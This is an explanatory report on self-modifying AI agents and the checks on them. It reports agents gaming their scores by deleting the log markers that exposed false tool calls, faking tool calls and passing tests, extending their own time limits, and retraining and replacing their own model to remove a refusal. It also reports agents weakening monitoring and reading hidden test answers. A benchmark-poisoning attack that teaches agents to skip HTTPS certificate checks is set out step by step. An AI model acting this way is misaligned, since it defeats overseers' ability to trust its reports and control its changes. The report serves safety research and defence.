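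Some hyperagents wrote themselves a memory and a program for tracking scores. In one run, a change to the paper reviewer reduced its accuracy from 61% to 52% and made it accept 94% of papers. The hyperagent recorded that it had overcorrected, then wrote stricter criteria for rejection. It could check its notes against scores it could not change, unlike the agents that stored all their past work as examples.

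The gains of these four systems are not directly comparable, because the systems began with different agents and used different tests.

| System | What it edits | What stays fixed | Example of a reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver | Model, tasks, scoring function | 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic puzzle |
| SICA | The agent's code | Model, benchmark | 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench Verified |
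| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, benchmark, diagnosis procedure, choice of parent | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its editing procedure | Model, benchmark, choice of parent | 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot |

### Editing the weights

A few experiments have let models edit weights directly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had fixed a known fault in a small language model by changing the smaller model's weights. Its score on a math test rose sixfold. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who did not take part, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

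Later that month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reported that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, had improved itself in this way. The model could run code that read and replaced its weights, and it could test an edited copy on practice problems. The software blocked the usual training methods. One available operation weakens whatever a matrix W adds to the model's internal state in a chosen direction u:

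new W = W − αuuᵀW

If W produces (4, 3), u points along the first coordinate, and α is 0.5, the new matrix produces (2, 3).

The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new math problems from 57.2% to 63.8% and reduced the number of answers that ran out of space. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without reaching an answer, so the edit seems at least partly to have weakened the kind of repetition loop that researchers had found in GPT-2.

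Each of the eight sessions began with the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another, although Fan and colleagues write that the model "keeps getting better" over the sessions. In five sessions, the model withdrew its edit after the software had tested it on problems the model could not otherwise use. In an earlier version of the experiment, without this outside check, the reported edit added only 1.1 points, though the two versions were not a controlled comparison.

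Smaller models of the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve any of its test problems. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit despite its own test results, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. GPT-3.5 had similarly made the Self-Taught Optimizer worse. A self-editing loop needs both an editor that can make useful changes and a reliable way to reject harmful ones.

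### Runaway experiments and missing markers

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners released the AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and describes the results in a paper. Its developers reported that in one case it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person intervened. In another case, it saved a full copy of the model it was training after every training step, nearly filling a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

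These incidents involved the code for an experiment. The AI Scientist did not change its own scaffold or the model that wrote the code. It could edit the time limit because the limit was in code it had permission to change. Strict limits on processes, storage and time, enforced outside the experiment, would have contained all three problems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a failure in which an agent changed itself. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without using the tool. One log contains a report of six passing tests that never ran. Zhang and colleagues set up a separate run of 150 rounds to reduce these false claims. The agent's software wrote markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's text, a checking program flagged the text as an imitated tool call.

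One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real changes, such as removing false tool calls from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the checking program used to detect false claims, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The program then counted no false claims, although the underlying problem remained.

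The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents because agents cheated in this way more often when they could see the program. This agent, however, did not need to see or alter the program to cheat. As with Eurisko's H59, the scoring procedure relied on a record that the system being scored could rewrite. If software outside the agent had recorded each tool call as it happened, the agent could not have removed the evidence.

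### An agent that replaced its own model

People built the systems above to modify themselves or to write experiments. In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular reported a test in which an agent changed its own model during ordinary maintenance. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent maintained an application that translated plain English into a fictional query language called kelp. The agent and the application ran on the same Alibaba Qwen model.

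The testers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers about kelp and asked it to make sure the application could handle questions on the subject. They gave it full access to the command line but did not mention training or replacing a model. The agent could have changed the application's code, but it instead trained the model further and deployed the new version, which also replaced the model the agent itself ran on.

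The training data contained six invented private values, including an API key (a password for software), an email address and a home address. After the change, the new model could reproduce the key and both addresses without access to the original data. Its weights had no label showing who may read these values, though a file containing them could have carried one.

In a second test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors and then told the agent that the application refused too often. The agent wrote a program that generated training examples containing the competitors' names, and training on these examples removed the refusal. An ordinary loop in the program wrote the answers, so the agent did not have to get them from the model.

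TechRadar does not report how many runs Irregular did or how often the agent did this. The testers also made the behavior possible by giving the agent full access and the same model as the application it maintained. But a company could easily set up its software this way without thinking of the agent as self-modifying. Whether an agent can change itself depends on which files and services it shares with the systems it is allowed to repair.

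### Whether failures guide the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine is supposed to learn from its mistakes, but a rising score does not prove that it does. If a system makes many changes and keeps the ones that happen to work, its best score can also rise. He saw that the system's random choice of failures made it possible to test this. If the failure in step 3 guides the edit, the child should solve that task more often than it solves the parent's other failed tasks. He defined the directedness of an edit as

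d = Y − R

Here Y is 1 if the child solves the chosen task and 0 otherwise, and R is the share of the parent's other failed tasks that the child solves.

Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 5 of them. If the choice of failed task had no influence, the chosen task would have a 5 in 40 chance of being among those solved. He added up these chances for 145 edits in the six public runs, including versions without self-editing or without an archive. By chance, 16.4 repairs of the chosen task would be expected, and there were 12. The children solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage as large as 8 points for the chosen tasks.

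The average edit also barely raised the overall score. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. But the changes in score varied widely, and He estimated their true standard deviation at about 6.4 points. If such changes averaged zero, followed a bell curve and were measured exactly by the benchmark, the best of ten children would still score about 10 points higher than its parent. The system could then build on that child and repeat the process.

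He simulated the run with edits that did not change the score on average. The median best score was 51%, close to the real run's 50%. When every working child replaced its parent regardless of score, the real system started at 20% and never exceeded 23.3%. The simulations took their settings from the same runs, so they show that selection could explain the gains but not that it does.

Although better agents did not make better edits, self-editing still gave the system more working agents to choose from. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when each agent edited itself, compared with 33% when the first agent made all the edits. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%.

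Feedback can be useful even when directedness is low. A change that removes a cause shared by every failure helps all of them equally, so its directedness is zero. A better file-editing tool may be such a change. The system also prompted o1 to propose general improvements, and the agent that implemented them was never shown the failure. The results come from one system, with models that are now several generations old, and from a single-author preprint.

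Feedback did guide the edits in He's controlled experiments. A small model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its own instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. The new instructions fixed that question 51.9% of the time and the other failures 27.4% of the time. Yet the average score fell by 19 points, because the revisions broke far more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. Many changed the line that set the length and format of the answer. More lenient scoring and a longer limit removed about half the loss.

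He also planted faulty rules, one of which told the model to write counts in words, so it would answer "five" where the scoring program expected "5". In 12 cases the model saw a failure caused by this rule, and it never corrected the problem. In six of them it attributed the failure to not following the rule, although it had followed it. Two of the revised instructions worded the rule more firmly, which shows that a mistaken diagnosis can strengthen the fault that caused the failure.

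A second study placed the line about answer format outside the editable text. Qwen's revisions of sound instructions then lowered its score by at most one point on average. Other details of the experiment had also changed, but the result suggests that even a very small protected layer can prevent much of the damage. Showing Qwen the question it had failed, instead of a similar one, raised the chance of fixing it by 20 percentage points. The increase for Phi-4-mini, another small model, was 7 points and not statistically significant.

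Repeated editing did not always lead to general improvement, even when the feedback guided the edits. Over eight rounds, Qwen gained about 13 to 15 points on new questions when its instructions contained a planted faulty rule that it could remove, but almost nothing when they contained no planted fault.

### Use inside AI companies

AI companies now have agents write much of the software they use to develop new models. Anthropic reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. This is much less direct self-modification than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because people still direct the research and the code includes far more than Claude's own scaffold.

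The share of code that an agent writes is also a poor measure of research speed. If programming takes 40% of a project's time and agents make it five times faster, the project becomes only about 1.5 times faster. Even if programming took no time, the project would be less than twice as fast. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of research speed due to AI.

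Even routine programming can affect the controls on the agents that do it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work.

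## Poisoned self-improvement and the checks on it, 2025–2026

A self-modifying agent that keeps whatever raises its benchmark score depends on whoever wrote the benchmark. Eurisko's H59 and one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine corrupted their own scores. Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could use the score to make later versions of an agent write insecure code.

### An attack through the benchmark

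In their threat model, the attacker supplies the benchmark, including its scoring program, but cannot alter the agent's starting code, its scaffold or the language model. The attacker might publish a new set of tasks, or an altered copy of a well-known one, and wait for a developer to use it. The attack succeeds if later versions of the agent put a particular security flaw into the code they write for ordinary tasks.

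Most of the experiments concerned secure web connections. When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate, and the program checks that a trusted authority has signed it. A program that skips this check still works, but it cannot tell the real site from an impostor who has intercepted the connection.

Roesner and Kohno prepared two sets of five programming exercises that involved reading a web page. In the clean set, the test servers had trusted certificates. In the poisoned set, the servers used self-signed certificates, as internal company servers sometimes do, so only a program that skipped the usual certificate check could pass. The scoring program did not test directly for this flaw.

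The starting agents ran the check by default, so they failed the poisoned exercises. The self-improvement step then analyzed the logs, attributed the failures to the certificates and proposed a general fix. In SICA and Hyperagents, the fix was a new standing instruction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it was a tool that supplied ready-made code. Scores rose, so the systems kept the changes.

Skipping the certificate check was reasonable for the test servers, but the agents skipped it everywhere. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, SICA wrote an instruction to provide a way to turn off the check "when needed", then turned it off in every solution on new tasks. With the open model Qwen3.5-397B, SICA skipped the check for a site and cited self-signed certificates as the reason, although the site had a valid public certificate.

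To measure the effect, the researchers gave each evolved agent three attempts at each of ten new tasks that neither mentioned nor required the flaw.

| System and model | Insecure solutions after poisoned runs | After clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | None reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
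| Darwin Gödel Machine with a changed prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | None reported |
| The same, gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |

The clean runs show that the poisoned benchmark caused the flaw. But the 30 solutions in each run all came from one evolved agent, so they are weak evidence of how often a new run would have the same result. SICA and Hyperagents had five poisoned runs in total, and all five succeeded, though at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as low as 55%.

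The flaw also appeared in tasks unlike the benchmark, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates, where the connection was a minor detail. The contaminated agents skipped the check in at least 10 of 15 solutions, even when only the web address showed that the connection used HTTPS. The programs otherwise worked as requested, so a user who tested only whether they worked would not have noticed the flaw.

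### Where the attack failed

The attack did not work on the published version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system's diagnosis prompt calls for general improvements, and in early experiments it never proposed the kind of code-producing tool that the attack required. Roesner and Kohno therefore changed the prompt to encourage such tools, which their attacker could not have done. Their results for this system apply to the modified version and show what a less careful design might permit.

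Even with the changed prompt, the attack worked with only one of three models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool in one run but never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built tools that left the check on by default. However, the attack did work on Sonnet 4.5 under SICA and Hyperagents, whose self-improvement prompts were more open-ended. A model's good behavior in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about its behavior in another. The experiments changed several features of the scaffold at once, so they don't show which one mattered.

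The certificate flaw was the most promising of five that the researchers tried. They dropped three after preliminary tests, either because a model wrote the flaw even without poisoning or because the proposed tools left it out. A fourth, a hidden command that made a program release all its records, failed in SICA and Hyperagents but appeared in 12 of 30 solutions from one run of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine.

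Two later benchmarks were more effective. One led agents to accept signed data without checking the signature in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system. The other led them to load configuration files unsafely in 9 to 30 of 30, though SICA and Hyperagents used a less dangerous form of the flaw. Roesner and Kohno showed that the attack is possible in several forms, but they looked for cases that would work, so their success rate is not an estimate of the risk from a typical malicious benchmark. Their poisoned sets also contained only poisoned tasks, so it is not known whether a few such tasks among hundreds of clean ones would have the same effect.

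### Persistence and Thompson's compiler

A developer who discovers the poisoned benchmark might replace it and let the agent keep evolving. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one contaminated agent from each system, for four to ten more generations.

| Benchmark used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned set again | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
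| The clean set | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security set with a certificate task added | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A set built to penalize this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean set did not remove the flaw because a program that skips the certificate check still works when the certificate is trusted. Removing the bad instruction would not have raised the score, so versions without it had no advantage.

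The result on CWEval, the general security set, is more surprising because the researchers had added a task for this flaw. That task never mentioned HTTPS, and the program received the web address only when it ran. The contaminated instruction therefore took effect only some of the time, and the agent passed about half its attempts. Its behavior on that task also did not carry over to tasks that mentioned HTTPS.

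Only the last set, which imitated the poisoned tasks and penalized the flaw, made a large difference. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept it but limited it to tasks that explicitly involve self-signed certificates. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but still sometimes used the unsafe one. To build such a set, a developer would have to know what the poison did and which words triggered it.

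This resembles Thompson's compiler, which kept its hidden tests when someone rebuilt it from clean source. In both cases, the fault survives clean input because the system processing that input already carries it. But Thompson's binary wrote the fault into each new version, while the contaminated agents only copied their files forward, including the bad instruction. Nothing in the experiments suggests that an agent would restore the instruction after someone deleted it, unless the agent was run on the poisoned benchmark again.

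The agent's fault is also easier to find, since it sits in files that a person can read, whereas Thompson's source contained no trace of his backdoor. A developer who still has the original agent can restart from it with a clean benchmark, but Thompson's victims had no clean compiler to return to. In a system with an archive, though, the developer would have to check every stored agent, because a later round could choose a contaminated one as a parent.

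In another respect the newer attack is worse. Thompson had to install an altered compiler, while this attacker never touches the agent.

### Losing safety without an attacker

Agents can draw the same kind of overbroad lesson from ordinary work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution. They studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored strategies from its attempts, with no change to the model's weights. In a separate test, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this work to 54.4% with the strategies in its context, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

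The researchers also gave leading 2025 models written histories of past cases and the feedback each had received. In one case, a medical assistant offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of the 40 cases. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the figure measures how models respond to a misleading record, not how often agents produce one.

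*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found a similar decline as systems kept evolving. Refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, after which the rates leveled off. The paper predicts that longer evolution would probably bring further collapse, but its curves do not show this.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of threats, is more pessimistic. It calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation would compound to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right (0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605), but both the 1% figure and the constant rate are assumptions. A process that levels off behaves more like an error loop with g below 1, though it may still settle at an unacceptable level of compliance.

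*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned from harmless tasks, and traced much of the decline to records that emphasize completing tasks. An agent that has seen only examples of compliance has little indication that it should sometimes refuse. Adding examples of refusal helped, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

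*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each evolving agent with one that did not evolve, because comparing an agent before and after evolution would not show which stored lesson caused a failure, or whether the failure was chance. Both agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user whose emails, finances, health records and other data filled 89 files. The evolving agent first did ordinary tasks, with feedback on whether it had completed them, and could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then froze it and gave both agents tasks that they could complete safely. In one example, an agent wrote itself a rule that had been useful in an earlier task, then later followed it and disclosed access details that the recipient did not need.

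Across three 2026 models, the evolving agents completed more of these later tasks in all but one comparison, and in every comparison they committed safety failures that the non-evolving agents did not. Part of the difference in safety failures comes from the method, because Das and colleagues kept safety tests that the non-evolving agent had passed, then revised the tasks to find cases where only the evolved agent failed. Their benchmark shows that self-modification can cause such failures and what they look like, but it does not estimate how many would occur in normal use.

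### What each check can see

A check on self-modification has to recognize a bad change even when it raises the score. SICA already used three copies of a language model, each with a different prompt, to review every proposed edit. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three supported making the insecure instruction "universal and unconditional". They objected to its complexity and lack of testing but not to its effect on security, which nobody had told them to consider.

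In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of SICA that proposes changes called its own instruction a "security anti-pattern" and suggested making it conditional again. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the unconditional instruction remained in the final version.

Three reviewers provide less protection if they share a blind spot. Suppose each misses 20% of harmful changes. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only 0.8%. If they overlook the same changes because they run on the same model and see the same evidence, all three could miss as many as 20%.

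Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer to SICA and instructed it to veto any change that raised a security problem. In the first generation, the reviewer acknowledged that skipping the certificate check appeared to weaken security but approved the change, partly because a stricter program would fail the tests. Half the solutions to new tasks were then insecure. In the next generation, it blocked a proposal because it traded security for a better score, and all the solutions were safe. Under the wording the reviewer defended, a program would try the check first and connect without it if it failed. Taken literally, that would still let an impostor in, since a false certificate also fails the check. This was a single run, so it shows only that the reviewer could approve or block such a change.

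One remedy they suggest but did not test is a software-enforced veto that disregards the score. This would remove the argument that persuaded the reviewer the first time. The score could still influence the decision indirectly, since an agent might explain in its proposal that the change is necessary for certain servers. An agent that proposes many versions of the same change also gets many chances to have one approved.

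The developer could keep a private benchmark that an outside attacker cannot influence and use it to test properties that every version must retain. Roesner and Kohno propose this too, again without testing it. Their result with CWEval suggests that the private benchmark's tasks would have to resemble real ones quite closely. The developer should also require every version to pass the private tests, rather than add their scores to the total. Otherwise, a change that gains five points on a public benchmark and loses one on the private tests would still raise the total.

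Ren and colleagues recommend hidden test sets for a related reason, to separate real improvement from adaptation to the benchmark. But in early runs of Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and reference solutions in the recorded history of the files it was working on. Roesner and Kohno fixed the leak before their main experiments and reported it to the system's developers, who confirmed it.

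Ren and colleagues also advise developers to separate whatever proposes a change from whatever accepts it. They would let the evaluator evolve only in limited ways, such as by adding tests, with a record for people to audit. That prevents an agent from deleting an inconvenient test, but it would also protect a poisoned test that someone had already added, so people would still need the power to remove tests.

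In code review, by contrast, a reviewer reads the modified agent itself and can ignore its score. Standard tools for finding insecure code could easily have caught the most obvious cases. An instruction that permits skipping the check "when needed" is harder to catch, because it looks sensible and does harm only when the model applies it everywhere. To find this problem, a reviewer has to test the code that the agent writes.

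Even those tests can mislead if they reveal what is being tested. The agents that had learned to ignore signatures wrote safe code on every task with a security-related name, such as "authenticate user", but often wrote insecure code on tasks with ordinary names. A tester who used only security-related names would have found nothing wrong. The agents' handling of certificates was less predictable, and one contaminated agent skipped the certificate check even in a task called "secure fetch".

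People can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, as Lenat did when he looked into H59's score. Roesner and Kohno cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which limited supervision substantially reduced the loss of safety during self-modification. The supervisor was a simulated human, so the experiments don't show how well real people would do over hundreds of changes. Those people would also need to see each change and the code it leads to, because a report of a rising score would look like good news.

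### A rule with two gates

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, propose an acceptance rule that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A system may adopt a change only if the change passes two gates:

- **Validation:** error on a set of validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new version must belong to a family of models, fixed in advance, whose capacity is below a cap K.

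Here ε allows for chance variation in the sample, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. Capacity measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. One standard measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points on a plane but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3.

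The cap matters because a family that can fit any pattern can also fit noise, so its success on a sample reveals little about new cases. With a cap and enough validation examples, there is a high probability that every model in the family has a validation error within ε of its true error. Writing V for validation error and R for true error, the guarantee takes three steps:

1. R(new) ≤ V(new) + ε, because V(new) is off by at most ε.
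2. V(new) ≤ V(old) − 2ε − τ, because the change passed the first gate.
3. V(old) ≤ R(old) + ε, for the same reason as step 1.

Together these give R(new) ≤ R(old) − τ.

Suppose ε is 3 percentage points, τ is 1 percentage point and the old version gets 30% of the validation examples wrong. A new version has to get the error down to 23%. At worst, the old version's true error is 27% and the new one's is 26%, which is still an improvement of one point.

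Each accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. The chance that the guarantee fails does not grow with the number of changes, because ε covers every model in the family at once. One earlier reason to demand proofs was that small risks could add up over many rewrites.

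Wang and colleagues also prove that the cap is necessary. If capacity can grow without limit, no amount of data guarantees learning for every distribution of examples. In one simulation, a policy without a cap ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the two-gate rule.

The rule would be hard to apply to today's agents. The paper gives the formula for ε only up to a constant:

ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

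where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the constant were 1, a very modest capacity of 10, 200 validation tasks and a 5% chance of failure would make ε about 25 points. A new version would have to improve by more than 50 points to pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points in its whole run on SWE-bench Verified, so this rule would have rejected everything. Wang and colleagues suggest rough stand-ins for capacity, such as the number of parameters or tools, but acknowledge that bounding it for systems that combine several kinds of change is an open problem.

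The theorem also assumes that the validation examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the system will face. A poisoned validation set breaks this assumption. The theorem then holds for the attacker's distribution instead, so each accepted change makes the agent better at what the attacker chose.

Suppose a share p of the validation tasks is poisoned. An insecure instruction lets the agent pass all the poisoned tasks, which it used to fail, and doesn't change its results on the rest. The agent's error rate falls by p, so with the 7-point margin from the example, the first gate accepts the instruction once 7% of the tasks are poisoned. The second gate is unlikely to help, since one extra sentence of instructions need not push the system past the cap.

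If the honest tasks also test for security, and the instruction makes the agent fail all of them, the error falls by p − (1 − p) and the attacker has to control 53.5% of the tasks. Most of this protection comes from what the honest tasks measure. If none of them measures security, a useful change that also introduces a security flaw would still pass a clean validation set, as long as the flaw leaves the score unchanged.

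### Whether the agent can still be corrected

In June 2026, Wang, Dorchen and Jin argued in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that testing current behavior is not enough for a system that can change how it learns. They argued that the system must also be teachable, meaning that after any series of changes its controls permit, it can still take in new information from people, including corrections, and act on it in new situations.

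An agent can become less responsive to correction without any motive to resist it. Suppose it learns from both task scores and human corrections, and the corrections sometimes lower its score. A change that gives corrections 10% less weight may raise the score slightly, so the system keeps it. After 20 such changes, corrections have about 12% of their original weight. The agent may still pass every safety test, because the tests cover its current behavior and not how it would respond to correction.

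The paper's title overstates its position. Wang and colleagues write that a safe agent must behave acceptably now and remain correctable later, and that ordinary restrictions are necessary. They would add teachability to the two-gate rule, so that a system also rejects any change that makes it too hard to correct. They recognize that this works only if the agent cannot rewrite the rule, so they propose outside approval, fixed monitoring software or hardware restrictions. Lenat had reached much the same conclusion about Eurisko's scoring.

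Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents were very teachable, since five exercises were enough to change how they wrote code for web connections. This teachability is also a weakness, because an agent that responds readily to outside evidence also responds to an attacker's evidence. Developers need an agent that only people with the right to correct it can change, which requires a protected record of where each correction came from.

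Teachability is also hard to measure. Proposed tests include giving an agent a fixed set of corrections and recording how much its behavior changes, and checking whether it can unlearn something within a set number of examples. The paper tries the first test on a small classification problem, comparing a model whose training stopped at a limit with one that kept training.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Kept training |
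|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Gain in accuracy from the corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The gain was 12% smaller for the model that kept training, in the direction the argument predicts. But the difference is only 0.0006, far less than the spread in either column. If the spreads are standard deviations across unrelated runs, reliably detecting a difference this small would take more than 500 runs of each kind. Neither model modified its own learning procedure, so the experiment, which Wang and colleagues call a toy example, illustrates the measurement more than it supports the claim.

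The attempts to clean up contaminated agents give a better idea of what can be measured, although Roesner and Kohno did not design them for this purpose. In each attempt, they applied a known correction to an agent that had modified itself, then counted how often the fault remained. In Hyperagents, the benchmark built to penalize the flaw reduced insecure solutions from 30 of 30 to none, while the general security benchmark left all 30 insecure. How easy the agent appeared to correct therefore depended on the benchmark.
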